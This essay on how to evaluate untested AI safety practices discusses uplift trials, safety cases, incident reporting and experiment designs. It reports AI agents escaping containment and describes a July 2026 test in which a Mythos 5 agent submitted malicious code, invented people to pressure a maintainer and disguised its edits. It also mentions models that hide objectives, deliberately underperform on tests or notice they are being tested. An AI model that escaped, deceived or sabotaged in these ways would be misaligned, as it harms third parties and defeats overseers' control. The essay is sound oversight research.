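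Researchers can also test whether an AI model gives people a dangerous ability, without waiting for anyone to misuse it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks modeled on the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models from mid-2025.

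Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but the result does not rule out that AI helps novices with dangerous biology. The ratio between the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, the result is compatible with anything from about 1.6% to 17% succeeding with it.

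The trial was too small because the tasks turned out to be harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI did help somewhat. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it gives a better idea of what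 the trial can rule out. An average benefit much larger than 2.6 times looks unlikely for these novices and these models.

A regulator deciding whether to restrict a model would need to know more than that. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The models tested are now more than a year old, and better models or tools might help more. An average over 153 volunteers is also weak evidence about the rare person with unusual skill, patience and bad intentions, who may account for most of the danger.

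## Deciding whether to adopt a plausible but untested practice

After all these checks, many practices will still look sensible but have little evidence behind them. A regulator could wait for better evidence, but a catastrophe might come first. If it requires a practice now, it may waste safety staff's time or make people feel safer than they are.

The second International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts produced in February 2026 under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". One Giant Leap's *The AI evidence dilemma* explains that waiting for perfect evidence isn't always possible, but acting without enough of it carries its own risks. The experts did not say how to resolve the dilemma, and Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* notes that they made no specific policy recommendations.

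### The argument over evidence-based policy

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) argues that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for a risk before they adopt "highly committal" policies to address it.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that demanding too much evidence before regulating can prevent that evidence from being produced. AI companies know most about their own failures and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and there is no data on harms that have never happened. Regulation may therefore be the only way to get the evidence a regulator is waiting for.

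Casper and colleagues also describe how tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. They point out that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies that AI rules might affect. These ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to pass process rules now. They list fifteen, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

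The two sides are closer than they sound, since Bommasani's high standard applied only to highly committal policies. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues later supported outside risk assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and all three are among the fifteen. The two sides now disagree mostly about which policies count as highly committal.

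However, both sides mainly argue about evidence that AI is dangerous. A borrowed safety practice also needs evidence that it works. Someone can be certain that an AI model could cause a catastrophe and still doubt that a daily safety meeting would prevent one.

### Precaution and parachutes

The precautionary principle has the same limitation. Under the weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity. Applied to AI, this stronger version would require a developer to show that a model is safe before training or releasing it.

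Critics find the weak version of the precautionary principle almost empty, since few people demand full certainty about anything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version forbids too much, because regulation also creates risks. Blocking an AI model that would have helped doctors could lead to deaths, so the principle seems to rule out both releasing the model and blocking it. Casper and colleagues also report that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose basing policy on estimates of the risk from very advanced AI, which they consider meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them.

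In 2014, Nassim Taleb and colleagues proposed a narrower version that applies the strong principle only to risks of ruin, meaning harm from which a society could never recover. This answers much of Sunstein's objection, because it leaves ordinary risks to cost-benefit analysis. People would still have to agree on which AI risks count as ruinous.

Even the strong version of the precautionary principle does not help much in choosing a safety practice. It might justify halting a training run, but it can't show that a checklist would make the run safer. The weak version requires measures to be cost-effective, and nobody knows whether an untested practice meets that requirement.

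People who find this demand for evidence absurd often cite parachutes. In 2003 Gordon Smith and Jill Pell searched the medical literature for randomized trials of parachutes, found none, and suggested that enthusiasts for trials volunteer for one. That trial is unnecessary because falling from an aircraft is nearly always fatal within minutes without a parachute and nearly always survivable with one. No confounder could produce such a large difference, and the reason parachutes work is plain.

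Few practices are as obviously effective as parachutes. In 2018, Michael Hayes and colleagues looked at treatments that medical authors had compared to parachutes. Researchers had tested many of them in trials, and only a minority of those tested had shown a clear benefit. Later that year, another team ran a parachute trial as a joke. Volunteers wearing either a parachute or an empty backpack jumped from an aircraft parked on the ground, and both groups did equally well. Similarly, a trial of an AI safeguard won't show its value if nothing dangerous can happen during the trial.

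Cutting off a test system's internet access may be an AI developer's closest equivalent to a parachute, a measure that needs no trial because the reasoning is simple and the effect should be almost total. Yet the OpenAI agent that escaped in September 2026 was supposed to have no internet access. Even when an idea needs no trial, somebody should test whether the equipment works as intended.

### A break-even calculation

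When a practice is not a parachute, it helps to work out how bad a catastrophe would have to be for the practice to be worth its cost. All the numbers here are invented. A practice costs 2 units a year and has a 30% chance of cutting the annual risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Otherwise it does nothing. The expected cut is 0.3 × 0.001, or 0.0003, so the practice pays if

0.0003 × loss > 2

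which means a loss of more than about 6,700 units. If a unit is $1 million, the practice costs $2 million a year and is worth having if a catastrophe would cost more than $6.7 billion.

Suppose there is also a 20% chance that the practice makes people complacent and adds 0.05 percentage points to the risk. This lowers the expected benefit by 0.2 × 0.0005, or 0.0001, to 0.0002. The break-even loss rises to 2 / 0.0002, or 10,000 units.

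If a practice can backfire, a chance of preventing a catastrophe isn't always enough to justify adopting it, however terrible the catastrophe would be. If the chance that the practice works is 10% instead of 30%, the expected benefit and the expected harm cancel out, and the practice isn't worth adopting however large the loss. At 15%, the break-even loss is 40,000 units, four times as high as at 30%. The result is too sensitive to these guesses to settle the decision, but two people can use the calculation to find which guess they disagree about. The grade of the evidence and the transfer test should both affect the guess about how likely the practice is to work.

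The same numbers can be used to estimate the value of a conclusive trial. The table assumes a 30% chance that the practice works, a 20% chance that it backfires and a 50% chance that it does nothing. With a loss of 10,000 units, for example, a practice that works saves 10 units a year and costs 2. A decision-maker who adopts it only after a successful trial therefore has a 30% chance of gaining 8 units, an expected gain of 2.4.

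| Loss from a catastrophe | Yearly value of the best choice without a trial | Yearly value of deciding after a perfect trial | What the trial adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 (decline) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0 (either choice) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 20,000 | 2.0 (adopt) | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| 100,000 | 18.0 (adopt) | 29.4 | 11.4 |

The trial is worth more when the stakes are higher, because a practice that backfires does more damage when there is more to lose. People who say that something is too important to wait for tests assume the opposite. If the practice could only help or do nothing, the trial would be worth at most 1.4 units a year, because it could save only the money wasted on a useless practice.

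No real trial would show for certain whether the practice works, because a direct test would require dozens of catastrophes. A trial could instead measure something related, such as escapes from a sandbox. If it gives a favourable result 80% of the time when the practice works and 30% of the time when it doesn't, then with a loss of 10,000 units it adds 1.2 units a year, half as much as the perfect trial. That may still be enough to justify an inexpensive trial.

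In the 20,000-unit row, each year spent waiting for results also loses 2 units, so it would be better to test the practice while using it. In the first two rows, waiting loses nothing.

### How untested safety work does harm

The 20% chance of complacency is an invented figure, but the problem is real. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish safety work, the activities an organization carries out to manage safety, from the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance, which may or may not prevent injuries. It also reassures staff that their employer values safety, demonstrates this to outsiders, and maintains the organization's safety rules. Only some of it changes physical working conditions.

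This model is theoretical, so it can't show how much safety work is useless, but it does explain how a useless practice could last for years. If an audit satisfies a regulator and reassures the board, nobody has much reason to ask whether it also improves safety.

In the talk *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, Provan (2020) says that piles of procedures can increase risk by giving people negative attitudes. An engineer who has filled in ten pointless forms may rush through the eleventh, even though it matters.

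The sociologist Lee Clarke described a more serious form of the problem in *Mission Improbable* (1999). Clarke's "fantasy documents" are plans for disasters that nobody knows how to handle, such as evacuating a city in a nuclear war or cleaning up a huge oil spill at sea. They resemble plans for routine emergencies and persuade the public that somebody is in control. Before the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, the oil industry had detailed plans for a large spill in those waters, but most of the spilled oil still escaped containment. An AI developer's plan for regaining control of an escaped model could easily be a fantasy document, because there is so little experience to base it on.

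An untested practice also takes time away from other work. If a developer has 20 safety researchers and a new practice takes each of them one day a week, the developer in effect loses four researchers. The practice is worth adopting only if it prevents more harm than those four would have.

Finally, rules outlast the reasons for them, as when a gun crew kept a man in position to hold horses it no longer had. This may happen faster in AI than in artillery. A rule that staff must read a model's written reasoning becomes less useful as models learn to solve hard problems without writing anything down, but reviewers would go on filing clean reports. Managers also have little incentive to scrap a useless rule, since nobody blames them for keeping it and they may lose their jobs if they drop it just before an accident.

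These harms weaken Casper and colleagues' claim that the downside of requiring some developers to register a system is practically negligible because the worst result is a bit of unnecessary paperwork. The claim is probably right about a registration form, but nine of their fifteen measures require developers to document something, and the total paperwork could be considerable. They recognize the danger that developers will treat documentation as a formality, so they want the public and the courts to be able to examine it.

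### Safety cases

Safety cases are a good test case because they are plausible and fashionable, and consist largely of documents. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, and aerospace, car and chemical companies have used them since.

A safety case starts with a claim, for example that a training run is very unlikely to let a model reach the internet. The developer breaks this into smaller claims, perhaps that the sandbox has no open connections, that monitors would detect an attempt to leave, and that staff would respond in time. Each of these needs evidence, such as the results of attempted break-outs, and an argument for why that evidence is enough. Developers sometimes skip the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticize one published outline of an AI safety case because it cites evidence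 for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack but doesn't explain how the evidence supports that claim.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in AI training. It called the guidelines an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make the safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, describes some sensible defences against wishful thinking in the guidelines. Someone from another team must write a dissent report looking for holes in the argument, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training also stops automatically if staff don't respond to an urgent alert in time.

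On 2 September 2006, a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The conclusion of its safety case, completed the year before, was that the aircraft was safe.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, described the failings in a speech to nuclear engineers. The air force had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod took no part in it, and few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although 40% of the risks were still open, including the fatal one. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) calls the result "paper safety".

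The inquiry's report, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, says the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. It blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Because of that record, people did not look for the hazard that eventually ended it.

One accident doesn't show that safety cases usually fail. But Haddon-Cave found many of the same faults across military safety cases, and an earlier inquiry into a British rail crash had found several of them on the railways. The faults also closely fit Rae and Provan's model, since the document reassured everyone except the people who could have corrected it.

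Very little research addresses whether safety cases reduce accidents. Nancy Leveson reviewed their use in 2011 and found almost no published evaluations. She also worried that people arguing that a system is safe will collect evidence for that conclusion and overlook the rest. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. But the requirement covered every platform within a few years and came with other reforms, so its effect is hard to isolate.

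The usual argument for safety cases in AI, as Feakins and colleagues describe it, is that safety-critical industries use them and have techniques that would be useful for AI, so AI developers should use them too. They object that AI researchers have adopted the name but dropped much of the method. In aerospace, for instance, a safety case covers decisions from the first design onwards, and an aircraft is safe to fly because of those decisions, not merely because it passed its tests, whereas many AI safety cases begin when the model is finished.

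This criticism is fair, but the larger gap in the reasoning is that nobody has shown how much safety cases contributed to safety in the industries that use them. Copying the method more faithfully would not fill that gap.

A better defence of safety cases does not depend on other industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. A written argument gives critics something specific to challenge. If a developer writes that a model can't escape because three monitors are watching it, a critic can ask whether the monitors might fail together. Despite the criticism, Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted to keep them in a shorter form that the armed services would write themselves, with crews and mechanics playing a major part.

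Exposing weak reasoning only helps if somebody then acts on it, and Westover (2026) doubts that anyone will. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* criticizes plans that would let a company deploy a model unless outside auditors found its safety case unconvincing. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so the auditors would have to rely on vague judgements while under heavy pressure to approve, and dangerous models would go ahead "with a stamp of approval".

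*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) identifies a more technical difficulty. Engineers usually argue that a system is safe for its intended use in a stated environment, and leave out deliberate misuse. The environment is hard to state for a model that millions of people use for whatever they like, and some of them will try to misuse it.

OpenAI's guidelines avoid part of Westover's objection because they apply to training as well as to finished models. But they are weaker in one way than the plans Westover criticizes, because OpenAI's own senior leaders hold the veto. The dissent report looks like the most valuable part and is also the easiest to test. OpenAI could plant a serious flaw in some safety cases and count how often the dissenters find it.

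### Four possible decisions

A developer or regulator facing an untested practice has more choices than yes or no.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | The practice is cheap, easy to drop and unlikely to do harm | Recording when testers receive the final version of a model |
| Adopt with a test and an end date | Waiting would be costly, and people can learn whether the practice works while using it | Safety cases with dissent reports |
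| Trial first | The practice is expensive, hard to undo or could do serious harm, and a trial could give a useful answer soon | Reorganizing a whole company on high-reliability principles |
| Decline | No believable benefit covers the cost, or nobody could tell whether a company had adopted the practice | A legal duty to have a "strong safety culture" |

The first step is the break-even calculation. If the practice would be worthwhile only under assumptions that nobody would defend, it should be declined. If it might be worthwhile, the next step is to consider how hard it would be to reverse if it turned out to be a mistake. A developer can drop its own reporting form in an afternoon, but a legislature may need years to repeal a law. A company may therefore be right to adopt a practice immediately even when a government should try it out first.

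Testing a practice before adopting it makes little sense when the hazard will arrive before the results. If a developer plans to start a dangerous training run next month, a two-year study of containment methods will come too late. The developer could use the most plausible method now and test it during the run. It could instead postpone the run, an option people often forget when they complain that there is no time for evidence.

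Before adopting a practice with a test and an end date, the developer should write down what result would count as success, who will measure it and when the practice will stop unless somebody renews it. For safety cases, it might require dissenters to find at least half of the planted flaws within 18 months, and reviewers to stop or change any run whose case has a serious flaw. If the dissenters find only a tenth of the flaws, the developer should redesign the process or give the time back to its researchers.

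A useful safeguard against rare disasters may reach its end date without any evidence that it works. So somebody should have to review the evidence at that point and decide whether to keep the safeguard, rather than letting it lapse automatically. If a practice takes a lot of staff time and has produced only paperwork, the decision to drop it should be fairly easy.

A regulator that rejects a practice can reconsider it later. If it decides not to require a "strong safety culture", it could say what evidence would change its mind, such as a survey that predicts serious incidents at AI developers and that managers can't easily manipulate. Until then, it could require something narrower that an inspector can check, such as that a developer respond within two weeks to every safety concern an employee raises.

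## Collecting evidence on the safety practices of AI developers

Finding out whether a safety practice works at companies that train AI models requires evidence from those companies, which more research on hospitals and reactors can't provide. Some data already exist, though companies and governments rarely collected them for that purpose.

### Data available in late 2026

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policies. Large developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

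The law's definition of an incident is narrow. As passed in 2025, it covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries caused by tampering with a model's weights or losing control of a model. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A model that breaks into a stranger's computer without hurting anyone would probably not count. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state's first anonymized summary isn't due until 2027.

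The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The code of practice that most of them follow sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. It also includes serious cybersecurity breaches, so it should cover more incidents than SB 53 does. These reports are confidential too.

Public databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, rely mainly on news stories. They are useful for finding out what kinds of failure occur, but not whether failures are becoming more common, because the number of entries also depends on how many journalists are looking for failures.

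Ratings of companies' safety frameworks cover only written promises. Stelling and colleagues gave 12 frameworks overall scores from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. They found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them, which limits what even a careful rating can show.

System cards and risk reports contain more about what actually happened. For example, Anthropic's risk report on its Mythos Preview model disclosed errors in the company's training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. But companies decide what to include in these reports, so a rival whose report mentions no errors may be more careful or less candid.

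Whistleblowers can reveal what a company does not disclose, although they are seldom typical employees. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who sees a colleague skip a test may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report illegal acts, and skipping a test may be legal.

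Staff surveys would reach ordinary employees, but there seems to be no published survey that asks the same safety questions at several frontier developers.

### Counts without exposure

An incident count means little without a measure of exposure, which is how much opportunity there was for incidents. It also matters how many incidents the company would have noticed. In this invented example, two developers report how often their models tried to escape a sandbox.

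| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Escape attempts reported | 12 | 4 |
| Hours of work by AI agents | 2 million | 200,000 |
| Reported attempts per million hours | 6 | 20 |
| Share of planted attempts that monitors caught | 90% | 40% |
| Estimated attempts per million hours | 7 | 50 |

Developer A reported three times as many escape attempts as Developer B, but B's models probably try to escape more than seven times as often. Hours are only one measure of exposure. An hour of hacking tests with internet access gives a model far more opportunity to do harm than an hour of summarizing documents, so a developer should report such different kinds of work separately.

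Incidents also need to be sorted by cause, because different failures need different remedies. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complains that people have lumped together several different failures from 2026. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, Anthropic and Meta connected tests to the internet by accident, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did so on purpose. A single count of "escapes" would hide these differences, although Martin thinks all of the cases lacked proper monitoring.

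### The July 2026 test incident

The AISI case is the best public example of how to investigate an AI incident. AISI was testing whether seven models could break into simulated computer networks. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full capabilities.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

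AISI published the total number of runs as well as the incidents. It ran the challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5, a rate of 21%. The tenth was one of 35 runs that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a rate of 3%. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs. These rates are less certain than the usual formulas would suggest, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

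The first report could not determine why it happened. Some faulty task instructions made the challenge look unsolvable by legitimate means, but the agent also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had specifically told it to leave outsiders alone. It had also described the people it was attacking as characters in the test, so it may have been confused about what was real.

To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with a simulated internet. During long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue.

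With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run with sixteen additions, so confusion can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours whatever conclusion lets it finish the task.

The researchers then kept the sixteen additions and added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs, down from every run. The researchers understandably find it concerning that the instruction ever failed, but it had a much larger effect than all the evidence about the maintainer. Stating in every task what the model must leave alone therefore seems an easy practice worth testing. The effect may differ when the instruction comes at the start of a task, where people would normally put it.

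Anthropic has disclosed four other incidents, in which its models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to be offline. It used similar replays to study three of them. In one of the three, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, but it kept going in most of the replays. Someone who had only the original record might have concluded that the model could be trusted to stop.

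Anthropic also corrected itself twice. In July it had called the incidents closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept saying they were in a simulation. It now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model said. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had also missed one of the four incidents. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

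One weakness of replays is that the model may recognize them. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented scenarios of the same general kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, while two later Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 1% or fewer. The later models may be better behaved, but they also suspected much more often that they were being tested. In Anthropic's reconstruction of a hacking test, the two later models took harmful actions about 30% of the time. A rate like this describes how a model behaves in a particular set of scenarios and should not be quoted as a property of the model alone.

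AISI and Anthropic both had reputations to protect, since AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had trained the model. They are sharing the transcripts with METR, a non-profit evaluator, for independent review. METR will have some unresolved questions to examine, including what the instructions prohibited. AISI wrote that it had not specifically told the agent to avoid using its open internet access, while OpenAI, according to CTech, said its model had used the internet in ways the test's instructions explicitly prohibited. Both accounts could be true if the instructions prohibited only some uses.

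### Designs for few companies and rare harms

An investigation explains one incident, but researchers need a comparison to learn whether a practice prevents incidents. There are too few frontier developers to compare whole companies. If two of four companies adopt a practice and then have the two best records, that isn't strong evidence that the practice works, because even if it had no effect, those two would have the best records by chance one time in six.

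There are more teams to compare than companies. A developer with 12 teams could randomly choose six to start using a practice this quarter and have the other six wait until the next. There are 924 ways to split the teams, so a clear difference between the groups would be hard to attribute to chance. The outcome measured has to be something that happens often, such as unreviewed changes to a sandbox. Staff in the waiting teams may copy the practice early, which would make it look less effective than it is.

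Emergency procedures are easier to test, with unannounced drills. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An outsider could check that claim by timing halts on jobs picked at random. If 59 drills in a row met the limit, the developer could say with 95% confidence that the system misses it less than 5% of the time.

But the 35 seconds cover only the time after someone gives the order. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. A drill should therefore start with a planted sign of trouble and record when someone notices it, when someone orders the halt, and when the job stops.

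Staff surveys can cover things that logs don't record, such as whether people have felt pressure to skip a test. An outside body should run them, repeat the same questions every few months, and withhold results for very small teams. If staff still fear exposure, each can toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" then doesn't show that the person felt pressure. If 120 of 200 people say yes, about 100 did so because of the coin, so roughly 20 of the other 100, or 20%, were reporting real pressure. The coin toss makes this estimate less precise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 34%.

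Developers could also register predictions before a release. Anthropic says its audits before release did not warn it of misbehaviour as severe as in its four incidents. If it had registered an estimate of how likely such an incident was, outsiders could now judge how far off that estimate was. One prediction proves little, because unlikely events sometimes happen, but a few dozen would show whether events that a company calls 5% likely happen about 5% of the time.

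### Planting flaws in models under review

Pre-release safety reviews are particularly well suited to experiments. Critics say that short deadlines make reviewers miss problems, and a developer could test this by giving its reviewers models with deliberately planted flaws.

Two exercises from 2025 are precedents, though neither set out to measure the effect of deadlines. Anthropic's researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. In December, UK AISI ran a similar exercise to compare ten ways of detecting models that deliberately do badly on tests.

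For the deadline experiment, a small group outside the review team would create the flaws and keep a sealed list of them. One model might write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain client. Another might give dangerous answers in only one language. Reviewers would know that some models contain planted flaws, but not which ones. A lottery would assign each review either the normal deadline, say ten working days, or a shorter one of four days.

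Suppose reviewers normally find 80% of the flaws, and the developer wants to be able to detect a drop to 65%. For 80% power, the number of flaws needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares found under the two deadlines. This gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.2275) / 0.0225, or about 135 flaws in each group. Detecting a drop from 80% to 75% would take about 1,090.

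The formula treats every flaw as a separate trial. If each review contains nine flaws, 135 flaws would require 15 reviews per group. But a tired or brilliant team will affect all nine results in its review. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between flaws in the same review, the developer would need 1.8 times as many reviews, or 27 per group. Using more reviews with fewer planted flaws in each would reduce the problem.

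If reviewers found 108 of 135 flaws under the normal deadline and 88 of 135 under the short one, the detection rate would be 15 percentage points lower under the short deadline, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 25 if the flaws are independent. Because a lottery set the deadlines, the developer could conclude that the shorter one caused reviewers to miss more flaws of this kind, and few claims about AI developers' safety practices have such good support.

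It would be much weaker evidence about catastrophes. The share of flaws that reviewers miss would have risen from 20% to 35%, but the risk of catastrophe wouldn't necessarily have risen by the same three quarters. That risk also depends on how often models have dangerous flaws and whether another safeguard would stop the harm. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, since somebody had to think of them first.

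A result showing no difference wouldn't prove that short deadlines are safe either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before wider internal use of its models. Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored use by staff. If a flaw appears only after weeks of use, a four-day review and a ten-day review will both miss it, and the experiment will show no difference between them.

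The developer can roughly estimate how many natural flaws a model has by having two teams review it separately. If one team finds 30 real flaws, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 12, or 50. The teams found 38 between them, so about 12 remain undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, because flaws that are hard for one team to find tend to be hard for the other.

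Planting flaws in a model creates a small risk that somebody could release the sabotaged copy by mistake. The developer should keep these copies away from its release systems and destroy them afterwards.

### Obstacles and remedies

Developers have good reasons to keep some results secret. A list of flaws that reviewers missed would help attackers, and transcripts may contain other people's data. The July investigation addressed this by having a few researchers at AISI and Anthropic read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. METR's agreement with Anthropic on the company's own four incidents, which initially runs for eight weeks, goes further by letting employees share confidential information with the investigators. For most purposes, the public needs only the number of flaws planted and found, and a description of how hard they were to find.

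Lawyers may advise a company not to run an experiment that tests its safety reviews, since a document showing that reviewers missed a third of the flaws could be used against the company in a lawsuit. A legislature could bar courts and regulators from using the results of registered safety experiments against the company that ran them. The protection should not cover the underlying facts. A company that learns its reviews are failing and releases a dangerous model anyway should still be liable for the release.

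Competitors that exchange information may also worry about antitrust law. They could send their results to an independent body that publishes only combined figures, and leave out prices, product plans and release dates. Researchers need planned release dates to study deadlines, so developers could give those to a regulator instead. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns, and they could issue similar guidance for AI safety data.

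When a measure affects a company's reputation, the company will be tempted to improve the number instead of the practice. For example, a developer that publishes how long it takes to halt jobs might run drills only on jobs that are easy to stop. It helps if an outsider chooses the jobs and keeps changing the flaws used in the drills, and if managers' bonuses don't depend on the results.

A harder problem is that incident reporting can put honest companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic found its fourth incident because it kept looking, and a ranking by number of incidents would place it below a company that never searched. AISI took a similar risk when it searched around 40,000 old transcripts for behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Regulators can reduce this disadvantage by publishing how hard each company searched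 alongside what it found, and by fining companies much more for concealing incidents than for discovering them late.

### Protected reports or mandatory disclosure

Governments can collect incident reports by promising protection to people who come forward, as aviation's confidential system does, or by making disclosure compulsory.

Protected reporting is better for learning about near misses and their causes. An engineer who accidentally left a test connected to the internet is more likely to explain how it happened if they can't be fired for the explanation. But nobody knows what share of events such reports cover, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. Mandatory disclosure makes that possible if the law defines the events clearly and somebody checks for missing reports. However, companies will have lawyers write the reports, and may interpret the definition as narrowly as they can.

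Compulsory disclosure and protected reporting can work together. Companies could be required to disclose events that an outsider can verify, such as a model gaining access to a system without the system owner's permission, while a separate body takes protected reports about everything else. A protected report should not cancel a company's duty to disclose a serious event, or companies would use these reports to hide such events. How well this would work at AI developers is unknown.

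### Who could collect the evidence

Developers can run drills and planted-flaw experiments without anyone's permission, but outsiders will trust the results more if an outside body holds the sealed list. AISI and METR are the obvious candidates to hold it. UK AISI has already tested the internal monitors of frontier AI companies by trying to get past them. CTech reports that after the July incident OpenAI promised to bring together national institutes, independent evaluators and other labs to agree on safer ways of testing. That group could also agree on common measures.

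| Body | What it can already obtain | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Reports of critical incidents, and summaries of developers' own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Near misses, exposure and detection rates |
| EU AI Office | Reports of serious incidents, documents on request and, in some circumstances, access to evaluate a model | A clear power to order experiments on a company's working practices |
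| UK AISI | Whatever developers agree to share | Legal power to demand anything |
| METR | Whatever its contracts allow | Legal power to demand anything |

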